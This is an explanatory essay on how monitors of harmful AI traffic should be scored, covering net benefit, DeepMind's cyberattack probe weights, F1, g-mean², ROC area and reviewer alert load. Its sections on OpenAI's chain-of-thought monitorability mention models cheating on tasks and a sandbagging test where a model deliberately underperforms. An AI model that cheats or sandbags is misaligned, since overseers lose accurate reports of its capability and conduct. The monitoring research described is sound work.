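Many people can say how high a risk would have to be before they acted, even if they couldn't put a number on how bad a false alarm or a miss would be. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, infer from this threshold how the person weighs the two errors. They wrote about medical predictions, but the method works for any monitor.

If *q*\* is the lowest risk at which someone would act, the threshold rule gives a cost ratio of (1 − *q*\*)/*q*\*. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would perform no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, nine of the ten biopsies are needless, so the doctor treats one missed cancer as nine times as bad as one needless biopsy.

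*Net benefit* uses this exchange rate to convert false alarms into catches and subtracts them. With TP for the number of catches, FP for the number of false alarms and *N* for the number of cases,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{q^*}{1-q^*}$$

The table gives the net benefit of three policies in the running example, in catches per million exchanges. Having no monitor scores zero.

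| Risk at which one would act | Cost ratio | Monitor A | Monitor B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10 | −10 | −901 | −99,890 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | −1 | −9,899 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 89 | 89 | −900 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 89.9 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 90 | 98.9 | 90 |

At a cost ratio of 100, monitor B is slightly worse than no monitor, although it catches 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

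Net benefit equals the prevalence minus the expected cost divided by *M*, so the two measures rank monitors in the same order on the same data and at the same cost ratio. NIST sets the costs and the prevalence in advance, whereas an evaluator using net benefit sets only the risk threshold. The prevalence then comes from the test data, because net benefit counts catches and false alarms as shares of all cases.

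This is sensible for a study of ordinary patients but misleading for a benchmark with an artificial share of harmful cases. If half the test cases were harmful, monitor B would have the higher net benefit unless a false alarm were more than ten times as bad as a miss. On the company's real traffic, B has the higher net benefit only if a miss is worse than about 1,000 false alarms. Calculating net benefit from the detection and false-alarm rates and the prevalence of harmful cases in live traffic corrects this.

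The method can also account for the burden of running the monitor. The evaluator decides the maximum number of cases they would put through a perfect monitor to find one harmful case, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the company would process at most 100,000 exchanges per catch, it subtracts ten catches per million exchanges, which lowers monitor A's net benefit at a cost ratio of 1,000 from 89 to 79.

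### The weights in Google DeepMind's probe metric

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of them are activation probes on Google's language model Gemini. For comparison, the team also prompted three versions of Gemini to do the same job. The team tested each classifier on two sets of ordinary harmless traffic, two sets of hard negatives (harmless questions about security) and five sets of attacks.

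The team scores each classifier with a weighted average of its error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The published scores of all 16 classifiers fit this formula, to within rounding:

$$\text{test error} = \frac{50 f_{\text{ordinary}} + 2 f_{\text{hard}} + 5m}{57}$$

Here each rate is the average over its group of test sets, and *m* is the miss rate. Kramár and colleagues state only the weights, so the averaging within groups is inferred from their published figures. Applying the weights to each of the nine test sets separately would give the top classifier 3.1% instead of the published 2.04%.

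The team also uses these weights to set each probe's threshold and to choose which of 100 training runs to keep. The paper explains the weights by saying that "true negatives are very rare", where "true negatives" apparently means real attacks. The team wants almost no alerts on ordinary prompts and will accept occasional ones on hard negatives.

A weight of 50 against 5 looks like a judgement that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and each rate has a different number of cases behind it. Matching the formula to expected cost gives

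$$r = \frac{5}{50} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The paper doesn't report the prevalence of attacks, so the cost ratio depends on the prevalence the reader assumes. The table shows how many false alarms on ordinary traffic count as much as one miss under these weights, and under an earlier version that gave misses a weight of 1.

| Assumed prevalence | Final weights (50 to 5) | Earlier weights (50 to 1) |
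|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, giving the false alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate still makes one miss count about 1,000 times as much as one false alarm. Monitors A and B would tie with weights of 50 for the false alarm rate and 5 for the miss rate, since 50 × 0.1 + 5 × 10 and 50 × 1 + 5 × 1 both equal 55.

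The weight of 2 on hard negatives can mislead in the same way. In the running example, hard negatives are 0.2% of harmless traffic, so a false alarm on a hard negative counts about 20 times as much as one on an ordinary prompt, although the team intended it to count for less. It would count for less only if hard negatives were more than about 4% of harmless traffic, which may be true of a product for security professionals but is less likely for a general chatbot.

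### How the price changes the ranking

The weight given to false alarms largely determines which failures do little harm to a classifier's rank. The table shows five of the 16 classifiers. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Classifier | Rank | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Average miss rate | Test error |
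|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 1 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 11.5% | 2.04% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 6 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 16.5% | 2.64% |
| Plain attention probe | 9 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Plain linear probe | 13 | 1.05% | 0.5% | 58.8% | 6.18% |
| MultiMax (Attn Trained) | 15 | 1.9% | 44.0% | 3.2% | 21.93% |

The MultiMax probe has the lowest average miss rate of all 16 but ranks second to last. About 20 of its 21.9 points come from false alarms on ordinary traffic, nearly all on long prompts. It scores a prompt by its most suspicious tokens instead of an average, so the rest of a long document can't dilute a short harmful passage. But a harmless document of a million tokens has many tokens that could trigger a false alarm. The plain attention probe, by contrast, missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts but raised no false alarms on the harmless ones,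 and it ranks ninth.

A monitor that flags 44% of long harmless prompts would be unusable as a filter that blocks requests, so its low rank seems deserved. Its exact score is less informative, because the team set the thresholds without using long prompts, and a stricter threshold might have worked much better for this probe.

The formula also gives short and long prompts equal weight, as if half of all ordinary traffic were close to a million tokens long. If long prompts were only 1% of ordinary traffic, the MultiMax probe's error would fall from 21.9% to about 3.8% at the same threshold. Another probe, which ranks eleventh with an error of 4.5%, would about tie with Gemini 2.5 Flash for first place at 1.9%. These figures are recalculated from rounded rates, but they show that a weighted score depends on assumptions about traffic as well as on the weights given to each type of error.

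Weighting false alarms heavily also magnifies the effect of chance. One extra false alarm among the 812 long harmless prompts raises a classifier's test error by about 0.05 percentage points. The gap between first and second place is 0.17 points, so different results on three or four prompts could close it. Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have large error bars.

The team raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 because the earlier weights led to too many misses. Under the earlier weights, the type of probe that the team later selected flagged only 0.21% of short ordinary prompts, compared with 0.7% under the final weights. But it missed 70% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, compared with 42%. The team also sometimes used hard limits on the false-alarm rates, but found the results confusing because a score could jump as soon as a rate crossed its limit.

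Raising the weight on misses from 1 to 5 also changed the winner. With a weight of 1, two of the team's own probes came first and Gemini 2.5 Flash was not among the top seven. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the first two places. Choosing weights after seeing results is risky, because a developer can keep adjusting them until its own monitor wins. Here the revision lowered the ranking of the team's own probes, and the paper publishes results under both sets of weights.

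A third weighting rule guided an automated search for new probe designs. It multiplied the false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts by 200, the miss rate by 4, and the remaining error rates by other numbers, then counted only the largest product. The rule therefore sets no fixed trade-off between the errors. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm product is 20%. Lowering that rate further doesn't improve the score while the miss rate is above 5%, because the miss product is then larger.

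### Where prices come from

Review time is the easiest cost to estimate. If a reviewer costs 30 dollars an hour and each alert takes ten minutes, a false alarm costs 5 dollars. Switching from monitor A to monitor B adds about 9,000 false alarms a day, which cost 45,000 dollars to review, and yields nine more catches. If no other costs matter, B is worthwhile when a missed exchange does more than about 5,000 dollars of damage. This calculation uses the same cost for every alert, which would be wrong if the company had to hire and train a much larger staff.

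When a false alarm blocks someone, the cost also includes the work they couldn't do and the chance that they leave. Elkan's 20 dollars for an annoyed customer is illustrative. A company could get a better figure by comparing how often wrongly blocked users leave with how often similar unblocked users do. If the company changes what an alert triggers, it has to re-estimate the cost of a false alarm, even if the classifier stays the same.

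Evaluators can ask people how they weigh false alarms against missed harms. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting with risks at which the decision is obvious, such as 1% and 99%, and moving inwards until the doctor is no longer sure. This is harder for rare harms, because few people have a feeling for the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. It may work better to ask about numbers of people, such as whether someone would wrongly block 1,000 users to stop one harmful request.

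It is harder to decide whose answer should count. A patient who weighs a biopsy against a missed cancer bears both risks. With a chatbot, the user who is wrongly blocked and the person harmed by a request that should have been blocked are usually different people, and the company that sets the relative weight of the two errors may be neither. Its answer shows how it weighs their interests, but not whether they would agree.

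An authority can also set the weight of a false alarm as a matter of policy, as NIST's organisers do for their contests. A shared weight makes entrants comparable and gives critics a specific number to dispute, but it may still be wrong.

The score above which a monitor blocks requests implies how many false alarms its operator will accept to avoid one miss, just as a cap does. This is true even if the operator has never set that number and doesn't want to. Vickers and colleagues argue similarly that nobody can use a predicted risk to make a decision without some idea of which risks are high.

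### Reporting a range when nobody agrees

People who disagree about the cost ratio may still agree on the monitor. In the running example, having no monitor is best if a miss is worth fewer than about 11 false alarms. Monitor A is best from there to about 1,000, monitor B from 1,000 to about 990,000, and flagging everything beyond that. If the company's support team says a miss is worth 20 false alarms and its security team says 500, both should choose A. If the security team says 5,000, it should choose B, and the two teams can concentrate on whether a miss is worse than 1,000 false alarms.

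A decision curve plots net benefit against the risk threshold for each monitor, and also for acting on every case and for acting on none. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) points out that the curve can be drawn from the test data without outside figures on costs. Readers decide how heavily to weigh false alarms when they choose which threshold to look at.

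Evaluators still have to justify the range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, and they end their graph for prostate biopsies at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before doing a biopsy. An evaluator who picks the range after seeing the curves can leave out the thresholds where a favoured monitor does worse. For rare harms, the thresholds also need a logarithmic scale, since cost ratios of 100 and 10,000 correspond to risks of about 1% and 0.01%.

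*Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* proposes summarising net benefit across the whole range of thresholds in one number, with weights for the different thresholds. This helps when one monitor must serve people with different preferences, but the average can hide the threshold at which the better choice changes. A company that can offer different settings to different customers should look at the curve itself.

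Uncertainty about prevalence widens the range. If the share of harmful exchanges is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the break-even between A and B could be anywhere from about 100 to 10,000. The detection rates are also uncertain. If they truly differed by 3 percentage points instead of 9, the break-even at the original prevalence would be about 3,000 instead of 1,000.

Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. That is reasonable advice if the company needs a monitor for tonight's shift. If it can wait, and the plausible range of break-even cost ratios includes ones its own staff defend, testing both monitors on additional harmful cases could settle the choice.

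## The price of a false alarm hidden in common scores

A company that doesn't want to choose a cost ratio can report a standard score instead, such as accuracy or F1. Each score's formula already contains a cost ratio, though the score looks neutral because nobody has to enter one. In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) ranked four classification methods on two datasets using ten such scores, and a method's rank could change radically from one score to the next.

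The table gives four scores for the running example. The last column shows how many false alarms on live traffic are as bad as one miss under each score. It gives two figures where that number depends on the monitor's error rates.

| Score | Monitor A | Monitor B | Never alerting | False alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9990 | 0.9900 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 9,999 |
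| F1, half the cases harmful | 0.947 | 0.990 | 0 | about 11,100 (A), 10,200 (B) |
| F1, live traffic | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0 | about 12 (A), 102 (B) |
| g-mean² | 0.899 | 0.980 | 0 | about 11,100 (A), 10,000 (B) |

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the monitor gets right. With *p*, *d* and *f* as before,

$$\text{accuracy} = pd + (1-p)(1-f)$$

Every error counts the same, so the cost ratio is 1. Monitor A makes about 1,010 errors a day and monitor B about 10,000. A monitor that never raises an alert makes only 100 errors, one for each harmful exchange, so it scores better than both.

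At a cost ratio of 1, an alert is worthwhile only if the case is more likely to be harmful than not. Only 8% of monitor A's alerts are correct, so deleting all of them improves its accuracy. The same problem can arise when the harm is common. Hand and colleagues imagine a disease that affects between 45% and 49% of every recognisable group of patients, where the most accurate rule is to classify everybody as healthy.

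Accuracy is still a very common score. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy. Flores and colleagues object that a court that judged its decisions by accuracy would treat a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release.

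### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{d + (1-f)}{2}$$

A monitor that never alerts now scores only 0.5. But the 100 harmful exchanges together count as much as the 999,900 harmless ones, so one miss lowers the score as much as 9,999 false alarms do. The two monitors would tie if a miss counted as much as about 1,000 false alarms. Here it counts for far more, so B scores higher.

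The implied price is always (1 − *p*)/*p*, so it rises as harm becomes rarer, as it does with Google DeepMind's weights. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, criticises the same assumption in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between *d* and *f* at any threshold. He thinks both this price and accuracy's price of 1 are almost certainly wrong for most problems, because people choose them for convenience rather than by considering how serious each error is.

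### F1 and F-beta

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. In counts,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of catches, false alarms and misses. True negatives don't appear. This makes sense for a search engine, which deserves no credit for the millions of irrelevant documents it leaves out.

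F1 depends on prevalence because it includes precision. On a test set in which half the cases are harmful, monitor B has an F1 of 0.990 and monitor A has 0.947. On the company's traffic, B's F1 falls to 0.019 and A's to 0.151. A developer who picked the monitor with the higher F1 on the balanced test would therefore deploy the one with the lower F1 in use.

The price hidden in F1 follows from rewriting the denominator as the number of alerts plus the number of harmful cases. One more alert adds 1 to the denominator. If the alert has a probability *q* of being correct, it adds 2*q* to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises only if *q* is greater than half the current F1, which corresponds to a cost ratio of

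$$r = \frac{2}{F_1} - 1$$

On live traffic, this ratio is about 12 for monitor A and 102 for monitor B. A miss by B counts for more only because B has the lower score. On the balanced test set, the ratio is close to 1 for both monitors. But live traffic has 9,999 harmless cases for every harmful one, so choosing a monitor by its score on the balanced set means counting one miss on live traffic as much as more than 10,000 false alarms.

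F-beta lets the evaluator give the detection rate more weight:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}$$

A common choice is β = 2, but on live traffic A still scores higher at that setting, 0.302 to 0.047. B overtakes A only when β reaches about 30, which implies a cost ratio of about 1,000, the same break-even as before. A company that knows its cost ratio would do better to use it directly, since few people could guess that a ratio of 1,000 corresponds to a β of 30.

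### OpenAI's g-mean²

OpenAI uses a different score for a different question. Many current AI models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. The evaluations need to compare the models being watched as well as the monitors. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues, scores them by the product of the detection rate and the true-negative rate:

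$$\text{g-mean}^2 = d(1-f)$$

The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of this product. The formula doesn't include prevalence, which here means how often the model misbehaves.

The blog post *CoT monitorability* explains why Guan and colleagues preferred g-mean² to F1. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating cases and 99% of honest cases for each of five models. The models should get equal scores because they are equally easy to monitor. But F1 is 0.99 for a model that cheats 90% of the time and 0.66 for one that cheats 1% of the time. (The post gives the second figure as 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66.) A reader would conclude that the better-behaved model was harder to monitor. F1 can also be high for a useless monitor. If a model cheats 99.9% of the time, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 above 0.999 but a g-mean² of zero.

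Accuracy also mixes the two properties. A monitor that never raises an alert is 99% accurate on the model that cheats 1% of the time and 10% accurate on the one that cheats 90% of the time, although it detects no cheating by either model.

G-mean² is a poor guide to which monitor to run because it leaves out prevalence. A monitor with a detection rate of 0.64 and a true-negative rate of 1.0 ties with one that has 0.8 for both. According to the post, the first monitor could be unacceptable because it misses 36% of misbehaviour. On the company's traffic, though, the second looks worse. It would catch 80 harmful exchanges a day instead of 64, but it would also raise about 200,000 false alarms, or 12,500 for each extra catch. Scoring the two monitors as equal therefore treats 12,500 false alarms as exactly as bad as one miss.

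Prevalence still affects how reliable the score is, because a model that rarely misbehaves provides few cases for estimating the detection rate. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a false result that arose this way in a test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The test compared the model's answers with and without a change to the task meant to induce sandbagging, and kept the problems on which the change seemed to have an effect. Late in one training run, g-mean² appeared to fall. By then the model was hardly sandbagging at all, and many of the remaining "effects" were chance differences between small samples, so the monitor was penalized for missing sandbagging that had not happened.

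The revised method uses 60% of the samples to decide which problems show a real effect and calculates the score from the other 40%. From about step 600 of the training run, too few problems qualified for a score to be reported. OpenAI plans to include these results in the documents it publishes with future reasoning models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), from another research group, uses g-mean² as its main measure.

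A rival score ignores false alarms. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores a monitor on the cases in which a change to the task was present and the model produced the outcome under study. It divides the share of these cases that the monitor flags by the minimum share it should flag, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores 1, however many false alarms it raises.

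### The area under the ROC curve

The scores so far each describe a monitor at one threshold, while the area under the ROC curve (AUC) covers every threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It is also the detection rate averaged equally over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%.

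That equal weighting is a problem for the company because its 23 reviewers can only handle a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which covers the first thousandth of the horizontal axis. The rest of the axis covers rates too high for the company to use, and in the upper half the monitor would flag more than 500,000 harmless exchanges a day. A monitor can gain a lot of area there without catching any more harmful exchanges that the reviewers have time to read.

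One alternative to the full area under the ROC curve is to measure only the area up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing this partial area by that rate gives the average detection rate within the limit. Another alternative is a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate. Precision compares false alarms with catches instead of with the huge number of harmless cases.

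Suppose monitors A and B are separate classifiers with one threshold each. An operator who wants fewer alerts then has to discard some at random, and one who wants more has to flag extra cases at random.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| Average detection rate, false-alarm rates up to 0.1% | 45% | 5% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, half the cases harmful | 0.967 | 0.987 |
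| Area under the precision-recall curve, live traffic | 0.074 | 0.010 |

A and B each have only one threshold, so their full ROC areas equal their balanced accuracies, and B's is higher. A has the higher partial area because B has to discard nine-tenths of its alerts to keep its false-positive rate within 0.1%. Precision depends on prevalence, so the precision-recall area favours A on live traffic but B on the balanced test. Recalculating the area with the expected live prevalence corrects this, as it does for net benefit.

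Neither alternative shows the company how bad a false alarm is. The partial area gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate below the limit, including rates much lower than the company needs. Flores and colleagues say that attempts to measure only part of the area have not produced a clear interpretation in terms of decisions and their costs. If the company knows its limit, the detection rate at that limit is simpler and more relevant.

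### Does the area use a different price for each monitor?

Hand raised a deeper objection to the area under the ROC curve. He starts with an evaluator who doesn't know the cost ratio and so averages a monitor's cost over many possible ratios.

1. For each cost ratio, a monitor has a best threshold, the one with the lowest expected cost.
2. Giving different weights to different thresholds therefore also gives different weights to different cost ratios.
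3. The area under the ROC curve corresponds to weighting each threshold by how many cases the monitor scores at that level.
4. Two monitors that spread their scores differently therefore get different weights on the cost ratios.

Suppose two monitors give accurate probabilities on traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. The first barely separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones and gives nearly all of them a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A threshold at that probability is best when a miss is as bad as about 10,000 false alarms, so the area under the ROC curve (AUC) puts most of its weight near that ratio. The second monitor gives 99% of exchanges a probability of one in a million and the rest about 1%, so most of the weight falls near a ratio of one million. How bad it is to miss a request for help with a weapon doesn't depend on which monitor missed it. Hand compares using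 the AUC to choose between monitors to measuring two people with rulers marked in different units and deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

Hand proposed the *H measure*, which uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. Ideally, researchers choose this distribution from their knowledge of the problem. Hand also suggested a symmetrical distribution centred on equal costs as a default for comparisons between studies. This default suits rare harms badly because about 94% of its weight is on cases where neither error is more than nine times as bad as the other, and only about three millionths is on cost ratios above 1,000. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) recommended an asymmetric default for problems where one class is much larger than the other.

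Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the trouble comes from the first step. Hand assumes that the operator always uses the best threshold for the cost ratio. They consider this too optimistic, because the best threshold on past data may not be the best on new data. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, without regard to the cost ratio. If all balances between the two kinds of error are equally likely, after allowing for prevalence, the expected loss is

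$$\text{expected loss} = \frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

The distribution of costs is now the same for every monitor, which removes the inconsistency. Even a perfect monitor has a loss of 1/4, because a random threshold is usually bad. On this reading, the area measures balanced accuracy averaged over the thresholds. Flach and colleagues also show that the H measure is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and argue that the H measure's default distribution is as arbitrary as a uniform one.

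Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, answered that the inconsistency doesn't depend on costs. It also arises if an evaluator averages the share of correct decisions over the thresholds, because the weight on each probability threshold still differs between classifiers. They accept the area as consistent when reviewers will examine a fixed share of cases, since each monitor must then flag the same number and the threshold should differ between monitors. But the area then treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they think is seldom realistic.

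The reply of Flach and colleagues gives the area a consistent mathematical meaning, but it gives the company little reason to use the area. Setting the threshold at the score of a random exchange, or choosing the review share at random, would flag half of all traffic on average, while the company's reviewers can read about 0.11%. Neither side disputes that the area correctly measures how often a harmful case outranks a harmless one. They disagree about whether it also measures how good the resulting decisions will be.

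### Choosing a score for the decision at hand

Leaving prevalence out of a score is an advantage when comparing models. G-mean² is a reasonable choice for testing whether one model's reasoning is easier to monitor than another's, and the area under the ROC curve is suitable for measuring how well a monitor's scores separate two groups. Publishing *d* and *f* alongside either one lets readers decide for themselves how heavily to weigh false alarms.

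A company choosing a threshold needs a score that reflects how it will make decisions. Flores and colleagues ask whether the company can decide each case separately or has a fixed quota, and whether it knows the threshold in advance. They recommend net benefit for separate decisions with a known cost ratio. With a fixed quota, the company can compare how many of the flagged cases are harmful. They consider the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves more suitable when there will be a quota but its size is not yet known.

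If decisions are separate but the cost ratio is uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. When the operator treats the predictions as true probabilities, this score equals the average cost over all cost ratios, spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. That scale gives only about 1% of the weight to ratios above 100, so they developed a version limited to a plausible range. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) similarly advise choosing a method of setting thresholds that fits what the operator will know, then comparing the resulting losses.

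To predict its daily workload, the company needs the flag rate and the amount of traffic. It can't get the flag rate from balanced accuracy, g-mean² or the ROC area. If monitor A's two error rates were swapped, it would miss 0.1% of harmful exchanges and flag 10% of harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy and g-mean² would stay the same, but it would raise about 100,000 alerts a day instead of 1,090.

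## Alert overload: measuring the work that alerts create

*Alert load* has two parts, the number of alerts a reviewer faces in a given time and the work they bring. The work also depends on how long each alert takes to check. At ten minutes each, monitor A's 1,090 daily alerts would need 23 people, but at ten seconds each, one person could check them all in about three hours.

Overload occurs when alerts need more time than reviewers have. A reviewer who spends ten careful minutes on each alert can read 48 in an eight-hour shift, and the forty-ninth has to wait, however serious it is. Desensitisation is a fall in people's response to alerts after repeated exposure, and it can affect even a reviewer with time to spare. Hospital researchers often use "alert fatigue" for a mixture of the two. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing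 vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, define it as reduced responsiveness to alerts that are too numerous, too unspecific or badly fitted to clinical work. Hiring more reviewers relieves overload but may not prevent desensitisation, because each of monitor A's reviewers would still see about eleven false alarms for every correct alert.

### Measures of alert load

A team can count its alerts per person per hour or shift, time how long each one takes to review, and track the backlog and the share of alerts that nobody opens. The *number needed to evaluate* is the number of alerts someone has to examine to find one true case, which is one divided by precision. Multiplying it by the minutes per alert gives the review time per true case found. The table applies these measures to a team of 23 people who review for eight hours a day and spend ten minutes on each alert.

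| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | about 1,090 | about 10,100 |
| Hours of review needed a day | 182 | about 1,680 |
| Reviewers needed | 23 | about 210 |
| Alerts per reviewer per hour, with 23 on duty | 6 | 55 |
| Number needed to evaluate | 12 | 102 |
| Review time per catch | 2 hours | 17 hours |
| Share of alerts unopened at the end of the day | none | 89% |

With 23 reviewers, monitor B's backlog grows by about 9,000 alerts a day and would reach about 270,000 after 30 days. If the company then switched B off, the team would still need 244 working days to clear the backlog.

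The staffing for monitor A is also too tight. The team can read 1,104 alerts a day, only 14 more than A raises on average. If alerts arrive independently, the daily total typically varies by about 33 in either direction, so it would exceed the team's capacity on about one day in three. Reviewers also take breaks, and if each spends six hours a day reviewing instead of eight, A needs 31 people.

Using one average time for all alerts can also mislead. Suppose reviewers dismiss a false alarm in five minutes but spend an hour on a harmful exchange. Monitor A's total falls only slightly, from 182 hours to about 173, but false alarms take up less than half of it. Monitor B's total falls from about 1,680 hours to about 930, because nearly all its alerts are false. The company should time correct and false alerts separately before it decides how many people to hire.

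### The order in which reviewers read

If the 23 reviewers take monitor B's alerts in random order, they open about 11% of them and find about 11 harmful exchanges a day, compared with 90 when they use monitor A. The company gains very little from B's higher detection rate while most of B's alerts go unread.

Reading the oldest alerts first also yields about 11 catches a day, but the delay between alert and catch grows each day. After a month, the team would be reading alerts from the fourth day, and the harm may already have happened.

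The team can find many more harmful exchanges by opening the highest-scoring alerts first. If B is the same classifier as A with a lower threshold, its 1,090 highest-scoring alerts are A's alerts, and the team finds 90 harmful exchanges a day with either monitor. If B is a different classifier, the result depends on how many of its 99 correct alerts are among the 1,104 that the team has time to open. If half are, the team finds about 50 harmful exchanges. It finds more with B than with A only if more than 90 of the correct alerts are among those it opens.

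An extra reviewer finds few additional harmful exchanges once the alerts are sorted. If A and B are the same classifier, the 9,000 or so alerts below A's threshold contain nine harmful exchanges, or one in 1,000. A 24th reviewer who opened 48 of them a day at random would find one harmful exchange about every 21 working days, while each of the other 23 finds about four a day. The company may still want someone to read a small random sample of the low-scoring alerts, because otherwise it may never notice a type of harm that the classifier consistently scores too low.

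### Alarm limits in industrial control rooms

Engineers in refineries, chemical plants and power stations have tried to set general limits on alert load, relying mainly on EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and on two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. According to ABB, which sells control systems, EEMUA 191 recommends a long-term average of under one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and under ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that all three publications treat a long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

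These numbers come largely from experience. According to Chemical Engineering, the targets draw on what companies on the drafting committees had found in practice, while ABB says that EEMUA 191 focuses on how much information an operator can process. The guide first appeared in 1999, a year after Bransby and Jenkinson's *Alarming performance* (1998) presented a survey of chemical and power plants for the UK's safety regulator. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covers 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third of them averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter had one or two. This is good evidence that plants can meet the target, at least in normal running, but it doesn't show that operators start to miss alarms above it.

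A long-term average can also hide the worst hours. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing from an oil and gas industry group, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. The plant's operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or 13 to 17 an hour, not far above the supposed maximum. During one incident they received 8,500, about 12 a minute. Investigators also found that the operators routinely ignored alarms, so a lack of time may have been only part of the problem.

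The company can't simply adopt these limits for its reviewers. A plant operator may deal with an alarm in a minute but also has to run the plant. A reviewer who only handles alerts but needs ten minutes for each is overloaded at seven an hour, well below the industrial maximum of 12. The limits are still useful for comparison. Monitor B would send each of the 23 reviewers about nine alerts every ten minutes all day, a rate close to a flood.

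### Alarms at intensive-care beds

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time. The monitors raised about 2.56 million alarms, 381,560 of them audible. The researchers reported 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse caring for two such patients would hear about 16 an hour.

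The measured load depends on which alerts researchers count and which beds they include. The figure of 187 is per occupied bed, and dividing by all 77 beds would give 160. Including the silent messages that appear on the screen would give about 1,250 per occupied bed. These choices make hospitals hard to compare. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and 771 in one intensive-care unit, but those units may not have been noisier than the ones in San Francisco.

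Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. One patient, whose heartbeat produced a weak signal on most of the sensors, accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The nurses checked only about 3% of the audible alarms, so the 88.8% may not apply to alarms about breathing or blood pressure.

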